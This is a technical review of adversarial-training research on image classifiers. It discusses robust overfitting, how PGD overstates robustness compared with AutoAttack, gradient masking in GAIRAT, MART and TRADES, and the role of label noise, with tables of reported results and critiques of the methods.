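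The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the best and last checkpoints, in percent:

| Dataset and network | PGD training | MLCAT, weight perturbation | MLCAT, loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 47.99 → 42.08 | 50.70 → 50.32 | 28.12 → 26.93 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 52.13 → 46.09 | 54.65 → 54.56 | 35.00 → 34.51 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23.61 → 18.41 | 25.66 → 25.28 | 13.41 → 11.35 |
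| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 45.09 → 40.36 | 51.90 → 49.76 | 34.48 → 32.33 |

Weight perturbation nearly eliminated the overfitting gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about halved it on SVHN, and it also raised the best robust accuracy. With loss scaling, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had 56.9% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 52.3% for PGD training, but only 28.1% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues say that scaling the loss makes a network sensitive to attacks that rescale its logits, and that they included this version only to verify the cause of overfitting. However, its small overfitting gap is weak evidence for that cause, because the network had so little robustness to lose.

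The success of weight perturbation doesn't show that small-loss images cause robust overfitting either, because perturbing the weights for all images can also reduce it, as SAM did. Yu and colleagues also tried the reverse, lowering the loss of small-loss images further, and the network still overfitted and became less robust. That supports their account, though a comparison with the same perturbation applied to large-loss images would have been more informative.

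*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) confirms that the weight-perturbation version limits how closely the network fits the training data. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, the network's average probability for the correct class was only about 0.4 on the training data, and 20% of the training images had a loss below 0.5. Adding an ordinary loss on unaltered images raised standard accuracy but also increased the share of small-loss images and reduced robust accuracy.

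### Do the findings conflict?

Yu and colleagues contrast their result with *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, which they read as attributing robust overfitting to large-loss images. But an image can have a high average loss over training and still have a small loss near the end. Suppose one image has a loss of 3.0 for 100 epochs and 0.5 for the next 100, while another has a loss of 0.5 and then 0.1 over the same periods. The first is harder, with an average loss of 1.75 compared with 0.3, but at epoch 150 both are small-loss images by the MLCAT threshold.

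That threshold is also high. A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 22%, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, or a probability of 1.8%. "Small-loss" data in MLCAT therefore includes nearly every image the network has begun to fit, and would certainly include a hard image it has memorized.

The images whose loss became small after epoch 100 caused most of the robust overfitting, and this result does the most to reconcile the two views. The network learned these images late, so on average they should be harder than those it learned earlier. Liu and colleagues found a matching trend, with the loss of hard images falling fastest in the late phase. Together, the two studies suggest that robust overfitting comes from fitting late-learned images too closely.

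One of Yu and colleagues' results is hard to explain if memorizing hard images is the only cause of robust overfitting. They left out large-loss images from epoch 100, so the network should have had no chance to memorize them, but it still overfitted. Perhaps the cut-off removed only the very hardest images and left enough moderately hard ones to memorize, since Dong and colleagues had to remove about 30% of the training set before the gap vanished. Alternatively, the network may be able to overfit to images of any difficulty once it fits them closely enough, though the networks trained on only the easiest images didn't overfit, which is evidence against this.

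The two views lead to different remedies, and the evidence here favours limiting how closely the network fits each image over choosing which images to keep. Under AutoAttack, weight-perturbation MLCAT raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points, while removing the lowest-quality 20% of images raised it by 0.1 points with PGD training. The weight perturbation itself may account for some of that difference.

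None of these studies directly tests whether the harmful small-loss images are memorized hard ones. Yu and colleagues sorted images by current loss and by when it became small, but not by difficulty. Dong and colleagues and Liu and colleagues ranked images by difficulty, but didn't leave them out according to current loss. An experiment could test this by ranking the images in advance, as Dong and colleagues did, and then training two networks on the full set. After the first cut in the learning rate, one network would skip hard images whenever their loss became small, and the other would skip an equal number of easy images with an equally small loss. If only the first network stopped overfitting, memorized hard images would be the cause. If both stopped, how closely the network fits the images would matter more than their difficulty.

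## Do low-quality examples make PGD overstate robustness?

A network trained on all of CIFAR-10 looks more robust under a PGD attack than one trained without the lowest-quality images, but the advantage disappears under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues took this as evidence that low-quality images cause overstated robustness as well as robust overfitting. A ResNet-18 trained with PGD on the full set had a robust accuracy of 52.07% under PGD-10 and 48.12% under AutoAttack, an overestimate of 3.95 points.

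### Removing images and measuring the gap

Dong and colleagues removed training images in the same two ways as before, lowest quality first or at random, and tested each network's best checkpoint with both attacks. The gap between the two results shrank significantly as they removed more low-quality images. When they removed images at random, the gap mostly stayed the same, and it was consistently larger than when they removed the same number of low-quality images.

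The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank mainly because accuracy fell under PGD but fell little or not at all under AutoAttack. On all three datasets, networks trained with PGD on the full set often had higher accuracy under PGD-10 than those trained on a reduced set, but about the same or lower accuracy under AutoAttack. Someone who tested only with PGD would conclude that the low-quality images had made the network more robust.

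A less robust network has less robustness to overstate, so a drop in robust accuracy could by itself narrow the gap. The random series is a check on this. Removing images at random lowers robust accuracy more, so if the gap were proportional to robust accuracy, it would have narrowed in that series too, and faster, but it did not.

The comparison uses best checkpoints because removing low-quality images also reduces robust overfitting, which can itself change the gap. Comparing last checkpoints would mix this effect with the direct effect of removing the images. In the PGD training run of Liu, Yang and colleagues described earlier, the gap between accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and under AutoAttack grew by 0.6 points from the best checkpoint to the last, on the same data.

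Using best checkpoints probably inflates the gap a little. Dong and colleagues presumably chose them by accuracy under PGD, since running AutoAttack after every epoch would be very slow, and this favours epochs in which PGD happens to do badly. But the bias affects both series, so it could hardly explain why the gap narrows in only one.

### The five-run check

AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy could be looser for one network than for another. Dong and colleagues were also concerned that its elaborate design might make it sensitive to the training data. They therefore took CIFAR-10 with the lowest-quality 20% removed, repeated the experiment five times and added four more attacks:

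- **PGD-1000** is PGD with 1,000 steps of 2/255.
- **Square Attack** is the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, here run separately.
- **RayS** sees only the class that the network predicts, and may make up to 10,000 queries.
- **The transfer attack** computes adversarial examples on a separately trained WRN-28-10 and tries them on the network under test.

The table shows how the robust accuracy of a network trained on the full set compares with that of a network trained on 80% of it:

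| Attack | Full set compared with lowest-quality 20% removed | Full set compared with random 20% removed |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 and PGD-1000 | About 2 points higher | Higher |
| Square Attack and RayS | No clear difference | Higher |
| AutoAttack and transfer attack | No clear advantage, possibly lower | Higher |

Including the lowest-quality fifth of the training set raises the number of test images on which the network withstands PGD by about 200 out of 10,000, or two points, without helping it against the other attacks. If the single-run accuracies given earlier are typical, removing that fifth roughly halves the gap, from about 4 points to about 2.

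Square Attack and RayS would be weak evidence alone, because both fool a network trained with plain PGD on fewer images than PGD-10 does. They are more convincing because, as the right-hand column shows, they detected the loss of robustness when Dong and colleagues removed images at random. They would probably also have detected a real two-point advantage over the other network. But the paper describes these results only in words and doesn't give the spread between runs.

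PGD-1000 shows the same false advantage as PGD-10, so too few steps can't be the cause. Unlike the strongest parts of AutoAttack, PGD uses a fixed step size and cross-entropy loss, and it doesn't target particular wrong classes. Any of these differences could explain why low-quality images make PGD overstate robustness, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

### Later evidence on the removal result

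No replication from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment with a random control. Lee and colleagues come closest. They weren't studying overestimation, but their removal experiment, described earlier, used both PGD and the stronger A³ attack. The table shows the gap between accuracy under PGD and under A³, in percentage points, for a WRN-28-10 at ε = 8/255. STL-10 is another dataset with ten classes.

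| Dataset | Training method | All images | Hardest 10% removed | All labels softened equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 4.64 | 3.62 | 5.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 4.38 | 3.40 | 4.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 4.46 | 3.59 | 4.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 5.14 | 4.52 | 5.46 |
| SVHN | PGD | 17.68 | 14.65 | 27.76 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 11.68 | 12.48 | 13.28 |
| STL-10 | PGD | 3.37 | 2.12 | 3.61 |
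| STL-10 | TRADES | 3.11 | 2.48 | 3.90 |

Removing hard images narrowed the gap in seven of the eight cases, all except SVHN with TRADES. This supports the result of Dong and colleagues on two new datasets and a larger network. There was no random control, so the narrowing could in principle come from the smaller training set, but the earlier experiment makes that unlikely.

In the last column, by contrast, Lee and colleagues kept every image and softened all labels equally, and the gap widened in all eight cases. So the labels and the loss affect the gap even when the images are the same. Their own method, which softens the labels of hard images the most, widened the gap on SVHN with PGD training to 34.52 points, although it raised robust accuracy under A³ from 35.2% to 42.0%. A large gap is therefore poor evidence that a network has fitted its hard images too closely.

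The gap also depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, it was 0.64 points at ε = 4/255 and 0.16 at 2/255, so there is very little gap for data quality to explain at small radii.

### Competing classes

Low-quality images might interfere with PGD because images from different classes resemble each other. Dong and colleagues call Airplane and Ship competing classes because some images in the two classes are likely to have similar features, such as a pale shape against a blue background. To test whether low-quality images interfere with PGD, they started with 10,000 high-quality CIFAR-10 images, split equally among the classes, and added 500 low-quality ones, a tenth of the number of training images in one class. They then trained a network on the enlarged set and measured its gap.

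| Images added | Effect on the overestimation gap |
|---|---|
| Low-quality, Airplane only or Ship only | Small increase, not significant |
| Low-quality, Airplane and Ship | Substantial increase, mostly on ships |
| Low-quality, Airplane and Horse or Ship and Horse | Not significant |
| High-quality, Airplane and Ship | Not significant |

The controls are well chosen. Low-quality images widened the gap substantially only when they came from both competing classes, and high-quality images from the same two classes didn't widen it. It isn't entirely clear from the description whether the two-class runs added 500 images in total or 500 per class. Either way, the runs with horses used as many images as the run with airplanes and ships, so the number of images can't explain the difference.

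Still, Dong and colleagues tested only one pair of similar classes, which they chose by looking at sample images, and they don't say whether they repeated the runs. Cats and dogs would be an obvious second pair. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) plots a robust ResNet-18's outputs, and cats and dogs are harder to separate in those plots than cats and ships.

### Overlapping perturbation ranges

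The network has to give the same answer everywhere within the range of perturbations allowed around each training image. Dong and colleagues suspect that these ranges overlap for low-quality images from different classes, which would distort the loss surface and make it harder for a gradient-based attack to increase the loss.

A colour value might be 100 in a picture of an airplane and 112 in a picture of a ship. With ε = 8/255, the first can become anything from 92 to 108 and the second anything from 104 to 120, so both can end up between 104 and 108. If the ranges overlapped like this for all 3,072 values, some altered images could come from either picture, and the network would be trained to label the same input both "airplane" and "ship". Fitting both labels as closely as possible may make the loss surface very uneven around those images.

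Taken literally, this requires two images of different classes that differ by at most 16/255 in every colour value, which is unlikely for two separate photographs. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* cites 2020 work by Yang and colleagues showing that the classes in benchmark image datasets are separated, which makes literal overlap even less likely. The idea is more plausible for the features the network computes from the images, since those of an ambiguous airplane and an ambiguous ship could easily be close together.

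Dong and colleagues also describe the mechanism in terms of features. An attack normally succeeds by adding features of another class. If ambiguous images of several classes share features, the attack may push images with similar features towards different classes, and become worse at exploiting the features of any of them. If so, PGD aimed at one wrong class at a time should lose much less of its strength than ordinary PGD. Nobody appears to have tested that prediction or measured how much the features overlap. The tendency of low-quality images to lie near the decision boundary is well supported, but how this would make an attack fail remains conjecture.

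### How GAIRAT weights its training images

If low-quality images cause overestimation, a method that emphasizes them more should have a larger gap. Dong and colleagues tested two such methods. One is geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT), which is PGD training with a different weight for each image. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* justifies this weighting with nearly the opposite of the data-quality argument. It argues that even large networks struggle to fit attacked images, so they should use their limited capacity on images near the decision boundary, which do the most to shape it. Images far from the boundary are already safe, and they can be so numerous that they outweigh the rest and lead to robust overfitting.

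GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to fool the current network. With at most K steps, the weight is

w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2

where λ sets how strongly the method favours images near the boundary. Dong and colleagues used λ = 0, and some of the original experiments used λ = −1. With K = 10, the weights are:

| PGD steps needed to fool the network | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = −1 |
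|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 0.9975 |
| 5 | 0.5000 | 0.1192 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |

For κ = 1 and λ = 0, the bracket after the 5 is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the weight is (1 + tanh 4)/2 = 0.9997. An image misclassified at the first step gets about 3,000 times the weight of one first misclassified at the ninth.

GAIRAT then rescales the weights so that they average 1. Suppose that, late in training, the network still classifies 80 images in a batch of 100 correctly after all ten attack steps and misclassifies the other 20 after the first. With λ = 0, each of the 20 gets a weight of about 5 and each of the 80 about 0.0002, so the network learns almost entirely from those 20. Images that the network misclassifies even without an attack have κ = 0 and get the highest weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* notes that one might discard misclassified images far from the boundary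 as outliers, but the method keeps them, so mislabelled images can get the highest weight too.

Dong and colleagues mistakenly write in two places that GAIRAT emphasizes images far from the boundary. Their formula gives more weight to images near it, which matches the original GAIRAT paper and two later descriptions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) and *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021). The mistake doesn't affect their argument, which depends on the formula being correct because low-quality images tend to lie near the boundary.

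### GAIRAT and MART under stronger attacks

The second method is MART, the variant of TRADES introduced earlier. It multiplies the TRADES penalty for each image by 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label of the unaltered image. This factor is 0.1 for an image with p = 0.9 and 0.8 for one with p = 0.2, so the harder image gets eight times the penalty for the same difference between predictions.

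Dong and colleagues trained both methods on all of CIFAR-10, along with the methods on which they are based. The table shows robust accuracy in percent, and the overestimation gap in points:

| Attack | PGD training | GAIRAT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.07 | 59.51 | 52.56 | 53.81 |
| PGD-1000 | 51.04 | 59.33 | 51.75 | 53.39 |
| AutoAttack | 48.12 | 32.34 | 48.58 | 46.57 |
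| Square Attack | 56.19 | 41.98 | 55.20 | 52.76 |
| RayS | 56.86 | 44.17 | 55.63 | 53.45 |
| Transfer attack | 62.24 | 58.06 | 63.19 | 60.73 |
| Overestimation gap | 3.95 | 27.17 | 3.98 | 7.24 |

GAIRAT's accuracy is 7.44 points higher than that of plain PGD training under PGD-10 but 15.78 points lower under AutoAttack. The black-box attacks show clear signs of gradient masking without AutoAttack. Square Attack fools the GAIRAT network on far more images than PGD-10 does, and even adversarial examples made for a different network work slightly better than PGD-10. Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 1,000 lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by only 0.18 points, so a longer PGD attack would have made the false result look more trustworthy.

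MART is a milder case. It beats TRADES by 1.25 points under PGD-10 but loses by 2.01 under AutoAttack, and Square Attack lowers its accuracy by about one point more than PGD-10 does. Lee and colleagues' WRN-28-10 results support this. Their MART network had 59.05% robust accuracy under PGD and 52.19% under A³, a gap of 6.86 points, while the gap for their TRADES network was 4.38 points.

Even in GAIRAT's original tests, a stronger attack reduced its advantage over plain PGD training. On a WRN-32-10, the advantage was 5.85 points under a 20-step PGD attack but 4.33 under one with five restarts of 40 steps. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* also reports that ResNet-18s trained either way fell to around 40% accuracy under an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and attributes this to a mismatch between PGD training and that attack. That mismatch doesn't explain the difference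 between the methods in the table, because both trained against PGD and only one has a gap of 27 points. The claim that GAIRAT relieves robust overfitting also rests on 20-step PGD attacks, so it needs retesting with a stronger attack.

These results fit the claim that low-quality images make PGD overstate robustness, but I think they support it less than the removal experiment does, because GAIRAT changes more than the emphasis on low-quality images. It nearly drops easy images from training, which plain PGD training never does, and it uses PGD to set each image's weight. If PGD fails on an image because the gradient is misleading, GAIRAT treats the image as safe and gives it little weight, so training does little to correct the flaw. This could produce masked gradients regardless of image quality.

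Dong and colleagues also don't mention an initial period of training with equal weights, which the original method uses for the first 30 of 100 epochs or the first 100 of 200. Their version may therefore have been more extreme. A fairer test of data quality would fix each image's weight in advance based on its learning stability, then compare the result with a run that assigns the same weights to images at random.

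MART isn't a clean test either, because it also replaces TRADES's ordinary loss on the unaltered image with a different basic loss on the attacked one. The cause is therefore less certain than the practical conclusion that a method that treats training images differently from one another needs more than a PGD test, however many steps the attack takes.

### TRADES with the same data and a different random seed

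The gap can also change greatly while the training data stay exactly the same. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Some runs were normal, while others produced networks with masked gradients. Two of the networks had these accuracies, in percent:

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
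| Unaltered images | 53.63 | 55.93 |
| PGD-10 | 24.41 | 28.72 |
| Square Attack | 24.26 | 12.15 |
| AutoAttack | 20.27 | 10.42 |

The unstable network's accuracy is 4.3 points higher than the regular network's under PGD-10, but only about half as high under AutoAttack. Choosing between seeds by PGD accuracy would therefore select the less robust network.

The researchers called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. They counted such runs for several values of β, the weight of the robust term in TRADES, and several batch sizes, with a learning rate of 0.1:

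| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

A high learning rate made instability more likely. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.1, but none were at 0.01. Instability also varied by dataset. With β = 3 and a batch size of 256, none of six runs were unstable on CIFAR-10, compared with seven of ten on CIFAR-100 and all three on Tiny-ImageNet. The study attributes this difference to the number of classes. More classes would also mean more pairs of similar classes, which the competing-classes account requires, but the datasets differ in other ways, including the number of images per class.

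Most of these runs kept the learning rate constant, which is unusual. With the usual cuts after epochs 100 and 150, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, with an average gap of 24.0 points, but no runs at β = 3 or β = 6 were. Dong and colleagues used β = 6 and cut the learning rate twice, so this instability probably didn't affect their TRADES results. The instability does show that changing only the seed can create or remove a gap much larger than the one they attribute to low-quality images.

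### How TRADES can defeat its own attack

The likely cause is the attack that TRADES uses in training, which increases the difference between the network's predictions on clean and perturbed inputs, the same difference that the penalty then reduces. The network can lower the penalty by becoming robust or by developing gradients that mislead the attack.

To detect a failed attack, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* uses an existing measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). If δ is the perturbation where the attack stopped and g is the gradient of the loss there, then

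FOSC = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g, and ⟨δ, g⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in δ and g. The result is the further rise in the loss that a straight-line approximation predicts within the allowed range. Consider one colour value with ε = 8, in colour levels, and a gradient of 0.5. If the attack has raised the value by 8, FOSC is 8 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.5 = 0, because there is nowhere further to go. If it stopped at 2, FOSC is 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. A high value therefore means that the attack stopped while the gradient still pointed to a higher loss.

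In the unstable run the researchers tracked most closely, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102. At about the same time, the network's accuracy on attacked training images caught up with its accuracy on unaltered ones. In some epochs it was higher, which means the attack was making the images easier to classify. The gradient of the TRADES penalty also spiked in some batches, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady.

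The training attack explains this form of overestimation better than data quality does. The strongest evidence comes from runs in which the researchers kept the TRADES training loss but generated the altered images with plain PGD-10. The training images were the same, but the average gap was 4.2 points, compared with 14.7 in the unstable runs. Accuracy on unaltered images was about three points lower than in regular runs.

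Some unstable runs recovered without help. In one, accuracy on unaltered training images dipped at epoch 142, FOSC fell to nearly zero, and training continued normally. This suggested a remedy, which is to disturb the network on purpose. After each epoch, the training program computes FOSC on the validation images. If the value exceeds a threshold, the program adds random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch, and it never saves a checkpoint with a high FOSC as the best one. The averages on CIFAR-100, in percent and points, were:

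| Runs | Unaltered images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.42 | 24.40 | 20.09 | 4.31 |
| Unstable | 54.24 | 27.63 | 12.92 | 14.71 |
| Same seeds as the unstable runs, with the remedy | 52.90 | 24.50 | 19.99 | 4.51 |

The remedy brought the gap back to normal with few drawbacks. Part of the benefit may come from its rule for saving checkpoints, because the unstable networks were chosen for the highest PGD accuracy, and choosing that way favours epochs with masked gradients. A run with the remedy's checkpoint rule but no added noise would show how much the noise contributes.

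The researchers also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which is similar to the technique that nearly eliminated robust overfitting in Yu and colleagues' experiments. With it, all ten runs at β = 3 were unstable, compared with seven of ten without it, and the average gap was 15.6 points. A technique that works well against robust overfitting can therefore fail against overestimation, even if low-quality images contribute to both problems.

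## What does label noise do to adversarial training?

Label noise means wrong labels in the training data. Even a few can make an ordinary network much easier to attack while hardly affecting its standard accuracy. Adversarial training may also produce label noise from correctly labelled images, because it alters images but keeps their labels. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) calls this implicit label noise and uses it to explain robust overfitting.

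### Wrong labels in ordinary training

Networks can often fit wrong labels perfectly and still classify new images well. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) tested whether such networks also stay robust to adversarial attacks. They built a two-class problem from one image of a 0 and one of a 1 in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each example was a copy of one of these images with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added. They generated 4,000 training examples, flipped the labels of a share η of them, and trained a small network, aiming for zero training error. Then they attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at ε = 64/255.

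When σ² was low, copies of the same picture were nearly identical, so the network couldn't learn different labels for them. It didn't fit the wrong labels, and both test error and robust error stayed low. When σ² was higher, the network could tell the copies apart and memorized the wrong labels. Test error rose, and robust error rose more. At σ² = 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of η while robust error jumped. With a larger network trained on all of MNIST, robust error also rose sharply with the share of random labels, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

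Sanyal and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why a few wrong labels are enough to make a network vulnerable. Suppose the data form ten tight clusters of radius ρ, each containing a tenth of the images, all of one class. With 7,000 training images and 1% of labels wrong, each cluster has about seven mislabeled images, and the probability that every cluster has at least one is 99%. A network that fits all the labels misclassifies these images, and every other image in a cluster lies within 2ρ of one. An attacker who can change an image by up to 2ρ can therefore fool the network on any image in the clusters, even if the network classifies nearly every unaltered image correctly.

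The theorem describes a mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect on CIFAR-10, because photographs don't form clusters as tight as it assumes at ε = 8/255. The mechanism appeared in the two-digit experiment, where most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. There were far fewer adversarial examples after 20 iterations, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, than after 160, when it had fitted the wrong ones too. But Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust.

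### Wrong labels in adversarial training

Adversarial training resists wrong labels to some extent. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinarily trained network fitted every training label. An adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. They take this as evidence that robust training ignores label noise, but the resistance was weak, since the network still fitted about seven out of eight wrong labels. Of MNIST's 60,000 training images, about 9,000 had random labels, and about 8,100 of those labels would have been wrong.

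They also found mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 that an ordinarily trained network fitted but networks trained with PGD or TRADES did not. They seem to have found these images by inspecting the robust networks' training errors, so we can't tell from these examples how many wrong labels such networks do fit. Many of the other training errors were correctly labelled but unusual images. They measured how unusual an image is by its self-influence, which is how much less likely a network is to classify the image correctly if it wasn't trained on it. Images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had a higher self-influence than is typical of their class, so adversarial training apparently fails to fit some rare but correctly labelled images as well as some mislabelled ones.

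Other researchers have also reported that adversarial training has some resistance to label noise. According to the survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), adversarial training makes networks more robust to label noise, and one method uses the number of PGD steps to pick out correctly labelled images. *NoiLIn* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a 2019 study by Alayrac and colleagues, which found that wrong labels in adversarial training lowered both standard and robust accuracy, but had a smaller effect on robust accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues found that in ordinary training, wrong labels lowered robust accuracy more than standard accuracy.

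More label noise makes adversarially trained networks generalize worse. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* varied the share of random labels from 0% to 100%, and the gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily until the network failed to converge. With completely random labels, TRADES converges but PGD training doesn't. The paper attributes this failure to unstable gradients. A small change in the weights changes the gradient of the ordinary loss only slightly, but it can also change which perturbation is worst. This can add up to 2εK to the change in the gradient, where K measures how quickly the gradient varies with the image.

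PGD training fit random labels when it started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones. Its usual failure to fit completely random labels is therefore an optimization problem, and the network has no built-in ability to recognize a wrong label.

### Adding wrong labels on purpose

Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind TRADES) found that adding wrong labels during training can reduce robust overfitting, which is surprising if wrong labels cause it. Their method, NoiLIn, changes a randomly chosen share of the training labels at the start of every epoch. The share starts at 5% and grows by a tenth of its current value whenever robust validation accuracy falls, up to a maximum of 60% with PGD training.

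They compared this with label smoothing, which softens all labels equally. The table shows the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

| Training labels | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) | Overfitting gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 48.09 | 43.30 | 4.79 |
| Smoothed by 10% | 48.60 | 43.44 | 5.16 |
| Smoothed on NoiLIn's schedule | 48.68 | 45.23 | 3.45 |
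| Changed at random each epoch (NoiLIn) | 48.74 | 47.93 | 0.81 |

Random label changes, averaged over many epochs, are nearly equivalent to smoothing. The third row uses the same schedule as NoiLIn, yet its gap is four times as large. A likely reason is that a network can memorize a fixed label, even a smoothed one, but not one that keeps changing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to more varied training data, but acknowledge that their explanation is only intuitive. NoiLIn also beat plain PGD training when up to half of the training labels were permanently wrong.

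The effect of a wrong label depends on whether training uses it to generate the attack or to update the weights. If it is used only for the attack, the attack pushes the image away from the wrong class and often further into its true class. The altered image is then about as easy to classify as an unaltered one, so standard accuracy rises and robust accuracy falls. The reduction in robust overfitting comes from using the wrong label to update the weights. Label noise therefore seems harmful mainly when training lasts long enough for the network to memorize it.

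### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

Implicit label noise can arise without labelling mistakes. Suppose everyone agrees that a picture shows a ship. An attack makes it look slightly like an airplane, so "ship" is only 90% probable. Adversarial training still treats "ship" as 100% probable.

Dong and colleagues work through a similar case. If we drew labels for 1,000 copies of this altered picture from the true probabilities, about 900 would be "ship" and 100 would be something else. All 1,000 copies are labeled "ship", so about 100 labels are in effect wrong. An attack that does this to every image in the training set has the same effect as at least about 10% label noise, even though no single image has changed much.

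The calculation uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Here the probability of "ship" differs by 0.1 and those of the other nine classes differ by 0.1 in total, so the distance is 0.1. The share of wrong labels is at least the average distance minus an allowance for chance. With 50,000 images, the allowance is 0.006 at 95% confidence, so an average distance of 0.1 means that at least 9.4% of the labels are wrong.

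The 10% is an illustrative assumption. Dong and colleagues didn't ask people to label attacked CIFAR-10 images, and at ε = 8/255 most of the changes are hard to see. Even at ε = 16/255, only the least stable images in the data-quality study showed visible features of other classes. The average implicit noise at the usual radius could therefore be well below 10%.

### The lower bound

Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the noise without assuming how far the probabilities change. They consider an ideal classifier that gives the true probability of each label, and an attack that takes one step of length ε in the direction that lowers the correct label's probability fastest. With probability 1 − p,

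share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2) · (1 − q) · (σ_min / L) − (ε²/4) · σ_max − √( ln(2/p) / 2N )

N is the number of training images, and q is the data quality, defined as the average true probability of the given labels before any attack. q is not the same as learning stability. L limits how quickly the label's probability can change as the image changes. σ_min and σ_max are the smallest and largest curvatures of that probability within the allowed range.

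The proof has three steps:

1. The attack lowers the label's probability by about ε times its slope. Curvature can reduce this drop by at most ε²σ_max/2.
2. The slope is zero at an image where the label is certain. An image whose label has probability f must be at least (1 − f)/L away from there, so its slope is at least σ_min(1 − f)/L.
3. The total variation distance is at least half the drop in probability. Averaging over the images turns 1 − f into 1 − q.

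A larger radius ε and more ambiguous images both raise the first term, so the bound links robust overfitting to ε and data quality. But the second term grows with the square of ε, so the bound doesn't keep rising with the radius. With illustrative values of 1 for L, σ_min and σ_max, 0.8 for q and a very large N, the bound is 0.75% at ε = 0.1, 1% at ε = 0.2 and zero at ε = 0.4.

If every label is certain before the attack, then q = 1 and the first term disappears, leaving a negative bound that gives no information. The ship example has q = 1, so its 10% comes from the total variation argument alone. Most CIFAR-10 images are clear, and the theorem does not guarantee any label noise in a dataset made up of such images.

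The curvature assumption is also hard to accept. The theorem requires σ_min to be positive, so the probability has to curve upward in every direction. But the proof relies on the curvature at an image where the probability is at its maximum, and a function can't curve upward at its maximum. Using the absolute value of the curvature could fix this, but an image has thousands of colour values, and there is almost certainly some combination of changes to them for which the probability hardly curves at all. That makes both σ_min and the first term close to zero.

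A second version of the theorem replaces the ideal classifier with a trained network. It requires many training images to lie close together, so that the network can estimate probabilities from groups of similar images. If each CIFAR-10 image has no others within radius ε, the allowance for chance grows from 0.006 to more than 8. A share of wrong labels can't exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative too. Wider groups would reduce the allowance but increase another error term. I think the theorem is best read as a formal sketch of the idea, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

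### Ordinary training on attacked images

If implicit label noise causes overfitting, it should do so even without adversarial training. Dong and colleagues tested this by using a robust ResNet-18 to attack 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images once, then saving the attacked images with their original labels. They trained a WRN-28-5 on these images with standard training for 1,000 epochs. The network clearly overfitted when the attack radius was fairly large, such as 16/255, but one trained on the unaltered images did not.

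The experiment rules out the explanation that robust overfitting needs an attack that keeps changing with the network. But large changes to the images might still cause overfitting for reasons unrelated to labels, so Dong and colleagues also trained networks on images with Gaussian noise, using a radius as large as 80/255 to make the test error comparable. Random noise makes an image harder to see without making a ship look like an airplane, and these networks didn't overfit.

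This is the best evidence for implicit label noise, but it isn't conclusive. Unlike Gaussian noise, an attack produces structured patterns that a network can learn, so the two kinds of images differ in more than their true labels. The clearest effect was also at twice the usual radius. One could test between the explanations by having people label the attacked images and training a network on those labels. If the original labels are the problem, the overfitting should mostly disappear.

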